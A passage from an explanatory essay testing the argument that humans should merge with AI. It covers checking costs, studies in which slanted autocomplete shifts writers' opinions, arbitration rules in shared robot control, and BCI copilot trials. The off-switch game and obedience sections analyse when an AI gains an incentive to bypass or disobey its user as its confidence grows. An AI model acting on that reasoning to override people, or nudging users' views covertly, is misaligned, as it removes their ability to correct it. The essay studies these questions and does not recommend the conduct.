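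How many corrections a person needs to send depends on how often things go wrong. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies a rule from control theory to regulators in general. A regulator fails if the corrections it has to make exceed the capacity of its channel, and the excess remains as error in the result. This rule is the best argument for Musk's case. If an AI's work drifted in ways that took 100 bits/s to correct, and only its user knew how, a user who could send 10 bits/s would leave most of the drift uncorrected. A robot that fetches things is unlikely to need corrections at anything like that rate, but a fast-moving system that constantly met unfamiliar choices might need them.

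Even then, faster output would help only if the AI used the information as the person intended. In Musk's comparison, the plant's owner already wants to make the plant happy and lacks only instructions. The owner is like an AI that tries to help people, but Musk has also warned about an AI that "goes rogue". More detailed instructions would not restrain an AI that did not try to follow them.

### Why checking can take longer than commanding

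Liang's simulation assumes that checking a decision takes a twentieth as much effort as specifying it. When the AI infers 99 per cent of its user's wishes, the user spends 10 units of effort on specifying and 50 on checking. The simulation mostly restates the model's arithmetic, but the reason checking takes more effort in total is general. An AI that predicts its user well reduces how much the user has to specify without reducing how much it produces for the user to check.

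An expert typist could write the 200-word instruction in 100 seconds. Reading the 50,000-bit report takes more than 18 minutes at 45 bits/s, the fastest normal reading rate that Zheng and Meister give. Reading a thousand such reports takes about 309 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, even though a single instruction could have ordered all of them. The reader's verdict on each report could be one bit, but reaching it means examining what the machine filled in. Checking a report also takes more than reading it, because a false statement can be as easy to read as a true one.

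An implant that sent signals out of the brain faster would save the typist at most 100 seconds and would not reduce the 309 hours. The shortage that premise 1 describes is therefore real, but in this example it lies in reading and judging, while Musk emphasizes output. An implant that also sent information into the brain would help only if people could understand the material faster, not just receive it faster.

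People have ways to reduce the load. Software can test some work automatically, and *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the share that gets checked:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human load)

Here m is the share of the checking that machines can scale up, and the formula applies when people have too little capacity for the rest. If m is 0.2 and people can handle half of their load, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. If the volume of work then doubles and the staff stays the same, the checked share falls to 40 per cent. The formula describes only capacity, and unchecked work may still be correct.

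Another option is to read a sample. Reading ten of the thousand reports takes about three hours and is enough to notice a mistake that appears in half of them. If only 1 per cent contain a serious error, a random sample of ten will include none of those reports about 90 per cent of the time. Rare errors also accumulate in long tasks. Liang calculates that an AI with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right has only a 36.6 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, if the steps are independent.

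Some restrictions work even if the person reads none of the machine's output. An AI that has no access to a bank account can't empty it, however slowly the AI's owner reads, as long as the restriction holds. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a result by Touchette and Lloyd that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit beyond what it could achieve without looking. Setting limits in advance is one way for people to control machines that work faster than they do, although such limits can't make a machine's report accurate.

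Checking can also be expensive when a machine does it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compared the cost of generating misinformation articles with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check them. With the cheapest generators, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and more than 20 cents to check. Web searches accounted for about two-thirds of the average checking cost. The difference came from having to find evidence, which the writer of a false article can skip, rather than from the limits of human reading speed.

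*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues from an economic model that the cost of automating work will keep falling faster than the human cost of verifying it, and that companies will respond by using more unverified output. In that case, people would lose control partly because companies decided that checking was not worth the money. A faster connection between person and machine could make checking cheaper, but companies would still have to choose to check.

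### When the machine supplies the words

Everyday writing software already suggests text for people to approve. When someone presses the tab key to accept a 24-word suggestion, about 120 bits of information are added to their essay, but their choice to accept it supplies at most 1 bit. Experiments show that such suggestions can affect both the writer and the decisions left to them.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant's slant affected both their essays and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

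In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) went back to the logs of that experiment to see how this happened. They analysed 1,291 sessions: 462 without AI, 423 with an assistant that praised social media and 406 with one that criticised it. Writers with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Reading and judging the suggestions evidently took up much of the time they saved on typing.

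When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. At those odds, a topic that otherwise had a 20 per cent chance of appearing would have about a 50 per cent chance. In the text that people wrote themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed, so someone who had begun a sentence about loneliness was likely to see a suggestion about loneliness. The comparison between groups is more convincing because people were randomly assigned to an assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

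Bhat and colleagues also watched replays of new writing sessions with 19 people and asked them what they had been thinking. The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. Yet one said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without the suggestions, and another admitted that after the first four sentences they accepted text without reading to the end of it. Some who disagreed with the assistant wrote rebuttals, so it still influenced what they wrote about.

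The entropy formula can overstate a person's contribution because I(Y;U) counts everything in U as the person's own. If the machine has already influenced what the person types, some of the bits in U came from the machine, and even the 2 per cent attributed to the person in the report example could be too high.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether AI autocomplete suggestions change people's beliefs in two further experiments, published in Science Advances in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, another received suggestions in favour of testing, and a third read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. Those who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position,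 on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The suggestions shifted views more than reading the list did, and the shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, those with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

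The researchers deliberately biased the assistants and measured only short-term effects, so the half-point shift shows what a slanted assistant can do in one sitting, not what ordinary autocomplete does over a year. Participants in these studies could already type any opinion they liked, which matters more for premise 1. One of Bhat's interviewees explained that coming up with a sentence took more effort than reading one and deciding whether to agree. A faster channel out of the brain would not have helped, because the writer had not yet formed the thought.

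A machine can fill in too much even when its instructions are precise. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, to compare the students' own revisions with those of three small commercial models, since superseded. The models often changed the meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", and a grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits". The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, so some of the changes may have been attempts to act on them, though that is a poor excuse for reversing the student's claim.

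In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and offered 55 of them a chatbot. Those who used it heavily produced neutral essays 68.9 per cent more often than the control group. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. The chatbot was offered at random, but participants chose how much to use it, so people with weaker opinions may have leaned on it more. The 28 who didn't use it, or used it lightly and mostly for information or advice, wrote essays similar to those of people without AI.

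Mor Naaman, who worked on both the Bhat and Williams-Ceci studies, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his.

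## How shared control divides a decision between person and machine

When a person and a machine steer a robotic arm together, both send commands many times a second, but the arm can make only one movement at a time. The person often can't review the machine's command before it takes effect, as a writer can with an AI's suggestion. Arbitration is the rule that combines the two commands or chooses between them. Premise 3 of the merger argument is that the person's part of the joined system decides. In existing systems, whether it does depends largely on the arbitration rule, which engineers choose.

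A person and a robot can share control in many ways. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 32 blended the person's input with the robot's, 18 filtered the person's commands, and 12 had the person and the robot take turns. Some papers used more than one method. The experiments were mostly small. Of the papers that tested more than two people, half had ten participants or fewer.

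### Blending two commands

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

u = w·u_person + (1 − w)·u_machine

Here u is the command the robot carries out and w is the arbitration weight, the person's share. Most robotics papers use α for the machine's share, which is 1 − w. Suppose the person pushes an arm to the left at 10 cm a second and the machine pushes it to the right at the same speed. The arm moves left at 4 cm a second if w is 0.7, and right at the same speed if w is 0.3.

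Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, argued that w, the weight on the person's input, should change with the situation, particularly with the robot's confidence in itself and in the user. Usually this means w falls as the robot becomes more confident about what the person is trying to do.

An earlier experiment shows what can go wrong. In *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to make a robot called HERB grasp the farther of two objects by moving their own arms. The robot calculated its confidence from the distance d to the object it was heading for:

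confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. In a "timid" mode the robot's share rose with confidence but stopped at a ceiling. In an "aggressive" mode the robot took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold. On some trials the researchers made the robot head for whichever object was closest, which at first was the wrong one.

The aggressive mode was faster for every user when the robot guessed the right object and the task was hard, but the timid mode was clearly better when the robot guessed wrong. Wrong guesses added about 30 seconds to tasks that took 28 seconds on average. Users also said that after seeing the robot make a mistake, they couldn't tell from its movements whether it was right the next time.

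More recent systems often keep the ceiling on the robot's share of control. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) capped it at 0.8 so that the person would always have some control. But at that cap, if the person and the robot command equal speeds in opposite directions, the arm still moves the robot's way at 60 per cent of that speed.

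Their system has a better safeguard in the way it calculates confidence:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

Agreement is 1 when the user pushes at full strength straight towards the object and −1 when they push straight away from it. Right next to the object, confidence is close to 1 if the user agrees with the machine and no more than 0.4 if the user fully opposes it. Opposition therefore reduces the machine's share immediately, whereas a measure based on distance alone falls only once the user has managed to move away. As a result, two systems with the same ceiling can respond differently to a user who objects.

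### Two safe paths and an unsafe average

Blending can also combine two safe choices into an unsafe one, and no choice of weight fully solves this. Suppose a powered wheelchair is heading for a pillar, and the user steers to the left of it while the machine's planner would go to the right. Both routes are safe, but their average, which nobody chose, goes into the pillar.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) made this objection to linear blending in general. Moving the weight w away from the middle avoids the collision, but a machine with nearly all the weight overrides the person's safe choice, and a machine with almost none doesn't help. The problem arises because the blend contains only one path from each side, and the machine may have already discarded a safe alternative close to the person's path.

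Trautman's remedy is to keep several safe paths, each with a probability, and to choose the final path by considering safety, efficiency and closeness to the person's intended route together. Even if the machine rates the right-hand route slightly higher, the method can choose the left-hand one because it is much closer to what the user is doing. Trautman proved that linear blending is a special case of this method in which each side has a single preferred path. The paper contains no experiments. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) continues the approach with a probabilistic framework for navigation, and cites earlier work that applied Trautman's method to wheelchairs.

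Averaging a person's choice with a machine's is suitable only where the options in between are also reasonable. If the person steers left around a pillar and the machine steers right, the average can steer them into it. There is also no acceptable compromise when the person wants to accept a job offer and the machine recommends declining it.

### How accuracy shifts the weight

Averaging is more defensible when both sides are estimating the same quantity, such as the position of a target. Let s_p be the typical error of the person's signal after decoding, and s_m the typical error of the machine's estimate. If the errors are independent and neither side is biased, the average with the smallest expected squared error gives the person this weight:

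w = s_m² / (s_p² + s_m²)

Statisticians call this precision weighting. In Trautman's proof, the weight for linear blending has the same form, but the person's term sets how closely the machine should follow the user rather than being a measured error.

Suppose the person's signal is off by 2 cm, and engineers gradually improve the machine:

| Machine's error | Person's weight | Change in the result if the person's signal moves 10 cm |
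|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.50 | 5 cm |
| 0.5 cm | 0.06 | 0.6 cm |
| 0.2 cm | 0.01 | 0.1 cm |

The person is equally good in every row, but their influence falls by a factor of 50. To move the result by 10 cm, they would have to aim about 1.7 metres away in the middle row and about 10 metres away in the bottom row.

If the machine's estimate of the target is accurate, giving the person little weight is no loss. In the middle row, the person's input reduces the typical error only from 0.5 cm to 0.49 cm. The low weight becomes a problem when the person wants a different object. A camera may locate a cup to within 2 millimetres, but if the person wants the glass 10 cm to the left, the machine's estimate of what they want is off by 10 cm. With s_m set to 10 cm, the formula gives the person a weight of 0.96.

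So the formula can give the person nearly all of the control or almost none, depending on which kind of error the designer enters. Errors of position are easy to measure in a laboratory, but errors about what people want are much harder, and a designer who leaves those out will give the machine too much weight.

### Acting on a guess about the goal

Many systems avoid this mistake by estimating the goal explicitly. They have usually predicted the goal first and helped only once confidence in the prediction is high. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) found that this can leave users without help for much of a task. When people used a robotic arm to pick up one of several bites of food, a system of this kind took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence level required to assist, and it assisted for only 31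 per cent of the time.

Their alternative is to act under uncertainty. At each moment the robot picks the action a with the lowest expected cost over all the possible goals:

minimise Σ p(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

Here p(g) is the probability that the user's goal is g. Q_g is the expected cost of reaching that goal if the robot takes action a now, given the current situation x and the user's current input u. The robot can start at once if there are three bites on a plate, because moving the fork over the plate and turning it the right way up is useful whichever bite the user wants. If the arm is midway between two objects, no movement brings it closer to both, so the robot has to wait until the user's input indicates which one they want.

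The method is called hindsight optimization because the robot chooses each action on the simplifying assumption that it will learn the user's true goal after its next step. It therefore never moves just to find out what the user wants. This is reasonable if the user is steering all the time, but would be a bad policy if the user gave no input.

In a separate test with ten people grasping objects, users finished faster and moved the joystick less than with a blending system, although they felt less in control. One user left movement in one direction entirely to the robot, because it always moved that way towards all the objects anyway, and used the joystick only to choose the object.

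The estimate p(g) comes from Bayes' rule, which updates earlier probabilities using new evidence. Javdani and colleagues update it using only the user's inputs, not the robot's movements. Otherwise, if the robot predicted that the user wanted the cup and moved towards it, that movement could count as evidence for the prediction.

### Telling the machine that it has guessed wrong

Even without that feedback, a user may find it hard to change the machine's estimate. Suppose that a machine gives the cup a probability of 0.9 and the glass 0.1. The user wants the glass and signals "glass" through a decoder that is right 80 per cent of the time. After one such signal, the probability of the glass is

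(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

The cup is still more than twice as likely as the glass, so a machine that acts on the most probable goal fetches the cup. After a second "glass" signal, the probability of the glass is 0.064 / 0.1, or 0.64, and the machine fetches the glass instead.

The machine is working properly when it fetches the cup. If this user wants the cup nine times out of ten, always fetching it is right 90 per cent of the time, while acting on a single signal as decoded is right 80 per cent of the time. With only one signal to go on, the machine therefore brings the right object more often by ignoring the user's signal completely.

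But the more successful machine fails only when the user departs from habit. A machine that obeys the decoded signal delivers the glass 80 per cent of the times the user wants it. The more successful machine never delivers it, so its user has no actual control over which object arrives.

When there are two options and the decoder is equally reliable for both, a single signal can overturn the machine's guess only if the decoder's accuracy is greater than the machine's confidence. One signal from a decoder that is right 95 per cent of the time would raise the probability of the glass from 0.1 to 0.68. If better prediction then raised the machine's confidence in the cup to 0.99, one signal from the same decoder could no longer overturn the guess. Under rules like this, the person has less influence over the decision when the machine predicts better, and a noisy interface makes the machine's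 guess harder to override.

The effect has a limit, because a person can repeat the signal. Each "glass" signal from the 80 per cent decoder multiplies the odds on the glass by four, so four signals in a row are enough to overturn a confidence of 0.99, and five are enough for 0.999. A faster channel would help here, because it would let a person insist more quickly. That supports Elon Musk's position, though a few extra signals a second would be enough, and a more reliable decoder would reduce the need for them.

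Repetition works only if the decoder's mistakes are independent. If the decoder regularly confuses the brain activity for "cup" and "glass", a second attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first. Misread signals also cancel correct ones. If the decoder is 80 per cent accurate, at least one of the first two attempts goes wrong 36 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the user wants one of the objects on the machine's list. If they want a spoon, Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability between the cup and the glass. Belsare and colleagues found that systems with a fixed list of goals did badly when the list was wrong or incomplete, and frustrated their 18 users. Their own robot builds its list from camera images. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that can detect the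 problem. If no goal on its list explains the user's input well, the robot hands back control, observes what the person does and adds the new goal. The person therefore gains control by giving input that a machine would treat as noise if it assumed its list was complete.

### Starting from the person's command

Another family of rules begins with what the person has asked for and departs from it only when there is a reason to. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI copilot to estimate the value of each possible action, where a higher value means a better expected result. The copilot then picks the action most similar to the user's command from among those that are good enough. An action is good enough if

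value(a) − worst ≥ (1 − t) × (best − worst)

where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest values available. The tolerance t runs from 0, which permits only the best action, to 1, which permits anything.

Suppose four actions have values of 0, 3, 7 and 10, and the user asks for the one worth 3. With a tolerance of 0.4, the cut-off is 6, so the user gets whichever of the two best actions is more similar to the one they asked for. With a tolerance of 0.8, the cut-off is 2, and the request goes through unchanged.

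Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The players could see the flags but the copilot could not, so it had to work out the landing site from the players' key presses. Every player landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. Player and copilot together also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, though they crashed more often.

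A person can have no direct weight in the command and still decide the thing they care about, as long as the machine treats their input as information about the goal. One of the simulated pilots in the same work only fired the sideways thruster towards the landing site and ignored gravity, which would have been a disastrous way to fly. It did best with the tolerance at 0, when the copilot chose every movement but used the pilot's signals to work out where to land.

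Conversely, a person may get most of their commands carried out but lose the few that matter, because which commands are carried out depends on the values the copilot has learned. In Lunar Lander, these values came partly from whether the landing succeeded and partly from penalties the researchers had chosen for speed and tilt. Some players found that the copilot stabilised the craft too aggressively and slowed the descent, so for them the rule enforced a preference of the designers.

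A safety filter only has to judge whether the person's command is safe. It lets safe commands through and either blocks an unsafe one or replaces it with the closest safe one. In the wheelchair example, it would let the user pass on either side of the pillar and intervene only if they steered into it. The filter doesn't need to predict where the user is going, so it doesn't push them toward a different destination. Hagenow and colleagues list recent filters for cars, fast drones and an assistive wheelchair.

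Such filters come closest to what premise 3 describes, at least if the definition of safety is narrow. If the designers count every unfamiliar route as unsafe, the user may have only one option left. Filters also leave most of the work to the person, and the users who depend most on an interface often need the machine to do more than veto their commands. Javdani and colleagues point out that filters generally need detailed input, which makes them less useful to disabled people who can control only a few of a robot's movements at once.

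### Taking turns and setting the weight

Some systems switch control instead of sharing each movement, so w jumps between 0 and 1. Hagenow and colleagues describe a "robot autocomplete" that watches a person begin a task and takes over once it is confident that it can finish. Other systems ask for help when their confidence drops, and one passes authority back to the person as the robot's vision gets worse. In one recent design, a large language model is given examples of when to ask for help and then decides when a robot should ask.

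Switching makes it clear who is in charge at each moment, but it matters a great deal who can make the switch. If the user can take back control at any time, the machine's turns depend on the user's consent. If only the machine's confidence triggers the change, the user may have full control for long periods but be unable to get it when they want it. A person who gives up control for a while may also need time to catch up with what the machine has been doing before they can use that control sensibly again.

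Users can also set the weight themselves, for instance by turning a dial during the task or asking aloud for more or less help. The tolerance in Reddy and colleagues' rule can serve as such a dial. This at least lets the user decide how control is divided. It works less well through a brain implant if the user's adjustments have to pass through the same noisy decoder as every other command, so a separate and very reliable "stop" signal would be valuable.

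A robot might combine these rules by blending commands, capping its own share and blocking any movement that would hit a wall. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, say that the human should lead the team, set its objectives and step in when necessary. They also report that greater confidence about the user's intent typically leads to more autonomous assistance. That assistance is compatible with human leadership if the machine is confident because it has understood the person, but not if it is relying on what the person usually does and today they want something different.

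### Steering a machine that has learned from others

Newer systems often have no explicit arbitration weight. They use generative models, which learn from many demonstrated movements and can produce similar ones. One method adapts diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It adds random noise to the user's command, then removes the noise so that the result resembles the demonstrations. The more noise it adds, the more of the user's command it loses. The amount of noise therefore acts much like an arbitration weight, although nobody can read the person's share directly from the final movement.

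Hagenow and colleagues also describe inference-time policy steering, in which a user sketches a path, marks a point or gives the robot a small push. The system uses this input to choose among the movements a trained model tends to generate, without changing the model. It has to balance the user's wishes against what the model has learned, because a sketch too far from the training demonstrations may not match any movement the robot can perform well.

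A user who can choose among a thousand fluent movements may have more useful control than one who has to direct every joint. But the demonstrations determine which movements are available, and the user usually didn't supply them. Hagenow and colleagues raise a similar worry about long-term use, which hardly anyone has studied because most experiments last less than an hour. If a household robot makes good coffee and terrible tea, its owner may start asking only for coffee. The robot would still score perfectly on any test of arbitration that measured only whether it obeyed.

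### When a machine has reason to defer

Engineers impose the rules described so far. A more ambitious idea is to build a machine that has its own reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this idea with a simple model. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, where U may be positive or negative. The person knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and give the person the chance to switch it off.

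Acting without asking has an expected value of E[U], and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who always chooses correctly, the person permits the action when U is positive and prevents it when U is negative. The robot's incentive to defer is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's incentive to accept the off switch can never be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would help or harm. The robot accepts the switch because the person's decision to use it gives the robot information about what the person wants.

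Suppose that the action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. The robot might be 80 per cent sure that it is good, or 99 per cent sure:

| Robot's choice | Expected value if 80% sure | Expected value if 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time | 6.8 | 8.9 |

When the robot is 80 per cent confident, it does better by deferring, even to a person who makes mistakes. At 99 per cent, it does better by bypassing that person, although the person is no less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the extreme case, that a robot certain of the person's preferences has reason to defer only if the person is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

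The basic game also assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the robot's payoff. In the right-hand column, deferring to an infallible person gains the robot only 0.2, so a delay that reduced its payoff by more than that would remove the incentive to defer. Slow communication therefore matters, as premise 1 supposes, because it lengthens the delay. But even when communication is fast, the robot has an incentive to defer only if it is still uncertain and the person is good enough at judging the proposal.

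This model depends on the robot trying to maximise value for the person. A robot with a different goal would have no reason to treat the off switch as helpful advice. The robot also has to describe its plan honestly, and the person has to know whether the plan is good for them. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied people who make mistakes, they used convenient assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the pattern of those mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. The choice depends on only five statistics, but the robot still isn't guaranteed to defer to the person.

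### Should a helpful robot obey?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modeled a person giving a robot a series of orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it, making serious mistakes less often than trivial ones. The robot shares the person's goal and tries to learn their preferences from the orders. Those preferences stay the same, and each decision is independent of the next.

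If its model of the person is correct, the best robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it does better by disobeying some orders. In simulations, it became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. People who make more mistakes eventually stand to gain more from a robot that sometimes disobeys, although the robot also takes longer to learn from their orders.

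A machine that knows its user well has good reason to treat a surprising command as an error, and it will usually be right. In the model, the user has no separate interest in being the one who decides. If people value making their own choices, including some bad ones, that value counts only if it is among the preferences the machine is trying to satisfy.

The result also depends on the robot having the right model. Milli and colleagues found that a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Someone might ask for a chipped mug because a friend made it. A robot that considers only whether a mug leaks and how far away it is finds no good reason for the order, so it brings a better mug. The person might then be better off with a robot that simply obeyed. If the model instead has added features that are irrelevant, the robot obeys too much,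 which is why Milli and colleagues suggest including more features than seem necessary.

They also favour a learning method in which the robot follows the person's first order as long as some possible set of preferences would make that order the best one. If the robot would reject even that order, this is a sign that its model is missing something, and it can become more obedient in response.

An AI connected to someone's brain would probably have more evidence about that person than any robot in these studies. In both models, more evidence makes the machine more certain, which gives it less reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes. A brain connection could therefore weaken the incentive that was supposed to keep the person in charge, even if the AI's only goal were to serve that person's interests. Designers could still require the AI to obey, or to stop when told, but leaving the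 decision with the person would sometimes mean accepting results that the AI estimates to be worse.

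## What happened when AI was added to brain-computer interfaces

The closest thing to a merger that researchers have tested on people is a BCI with an AI copilot, software that infers the user's goal and adds its own commands. The experiments are small and none used a two-way implant, but people and machines did act together in them, so we can ask what each contributed.

### A copilot for a cursor

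The best-known experiment comes from Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity through the scalp using electroencephalography (EEG), with a cap of 64 electrodes. EEG requires no surgery, but its signal is much noisier than an implant's. Three of the four participants were healthy, and the fourth had a spinal cord injury and could not move his legs. He steered a cursor left by trying to move his left leg, right by trying to move his right leg, up by trying to move both, and down by keeping still. The healthy participants moved their hands and feet instead.

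EEG also picks up eye movements, and people look where they want a cursor to go, so a decoder can appear to detect an intended movement when it is tracking the eyes. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues trained the decoder on trials in which where a participant looked was unrelated to which limb they moved. Afterwards, the researchers could not predict the target's location from the decoder's internal signals better than chance.

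In the main test, participants had to move the cursor to a 2.3 cm-wide target at one of eight positions around a circle and hold it there for half a second. The copilot received the cursor's position, its decoded velocity, and a list of nine possible goals (the eight positions and the centre), but not which goal was correct. It estimated the probability of each goal from the cursor's movement, then pulled the cursor as if each goal were a magnet, with the most likely goal pulling hardest.

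With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit 3.9 times as many targets a minute, and the healthy participants hit 2.1 times as many. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports these figures from the published paper; the preprint gave 4.3 and 2.3. Most of the improvement came at the end of the movement. The copilot did not significantly shorten the time taken to touch the target, but it cut the median time spent settling on it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

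The copilot mainly steadied the movement. The person still chose among the eight targets, which takes 3 bits of information, since a copilot with no signal from the user would have picked the right target about one time in eight. In earlier sessions with no copilot and mostly larger targets, the paralysed participant typically took 10.1 seconds to reach each one, or about 0.3 bits/s. Even four times that rate is less than half the 2.9 bits/s that Card and colleagues measured for a man with an implant, although the two tasks were different.

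The gain also depended on the list of goals. Lee and colleagues note that in tasks without one, such as free drawing, their system becomes an ordinary BCI. A copilot that kept pulling towards eight fixed points would presumably make drawing harder.

### A robotic arm that grasps by itself

The copilot for the robotic arm was much simpler. A camera and an object-recognition model located coloured blocks and crosses on a table. The participant steered the arm over the table in two dimensions, and the computer set its height. The copilot made the gripper pick up a block whenever it came within 2.54 cm of one, and put the block down whenever it came that close to a cross, without guessing what the participant wanted.

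To measure the copilot's effect, the researchers asked participants to move one block to one cross, allowing 40 seconds of steering for each half of the task. Without the copilot, the arm tried to grasp only after the participant had kept it within a 6 cm radius for four seconds. According to the supplement to the journal article *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, the paralysed participant failed all 32 trials without the copilot and succeeded in 10 of 32 with it. The healthy participants went from 25 successes in 80 trials to 63.

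The arm task partly compared two ways of triggering a grasp. The unaided version required four seconds of keeping still, which participants found hardest in the cursor task. Any reliable "grasp" signal, such as a switch, might have produced some of the same improvement without AI.

The harder task was to move four scattered blocks to four crosses in a set order. The paralysed participant moved 93 per cent of the blocks to the right place, in a median time of 392 seconds. The healthy participants moved all of them correctly in 136 seconds. He probably did better here than in the single-block test because he could correct mistakes, such as by putting back a block he had picked up by accident. UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he could not complete the task without AI. The supplement lists unaided trials only for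 the single-block test, but he failed all 32 of those, so he was unlikely to manage four blocks in a row.

In this task, the paralysed participant had real control over the result. There are 4! × 4! = 576 ways to pair the blocks with the crosses and order the moves, so the instructions contained log₂ 576, or about 9.2 bits. The copilot had none of that information and could have produced the right arrangement on its own only by luck. The result followed instructions that only the participant had, which is the kind of evidence premise 3 needs, although 9.2 bits in six and a half minutes is very little.

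In four of his seven trials at this task, the researchers tried a more ambitious rule that also used the direction of his steering to infer which object he was heading for. Twice the arm reached a cross but failed to put the block down, which delayed him by 18.4 and 10.7 seconds, and once it picked up the wrong block. These are only three incidents, but all of them happened while the copilot was inferring his goal.

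Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), noted that the study had only one patient and that its tasks did not simulate daily life. The researchers also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each, but could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue. Fernández said that the AI helped "without taking control away from the user", which is a fair description because this copilot did so little. Lee and colleagues expect future copilots to guide the arm's whole path, and acknowledge that such assistance may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them.

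### Three levels of automation in a simulated kitchen

Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, tested what happens when the machine takes over more of the work. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, where each person directed a robot. The researchers assigned everyone a food and a drink, and a pair succeeded if both people had the right items in front of them within ten minutes. Each pair tried three modes:

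| Mode | What users did | Successful pairs | Average completion time | Average time spent giving commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | Steered the robot and chose objects by eye, chose actions by EEG | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 483 s | 250 s |
| Shared autonomy | Chose destinations and objects by eye, chose actions by EEG | 12 of 15 (80%) | 425 s | 143 s |
| Full automation | Chose a food and a drink by EEG | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 151 s | 17 s |

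Both of the more automated modes were clearly more successful than assisted teleoperation. The difference between 80 and 66.7 per cent is two pairs out of 15 and was not statistically significant.

The modes also differed in how users communicated their choices. In tests, the EEG software distinguished an imagined left movement from an imagined right one 59 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Under full automation, the two users together had to make four choices this way. If the choices were independent and nobody corrected errors, the software would get all four right about 12 per cent of the time (0.59⁴).

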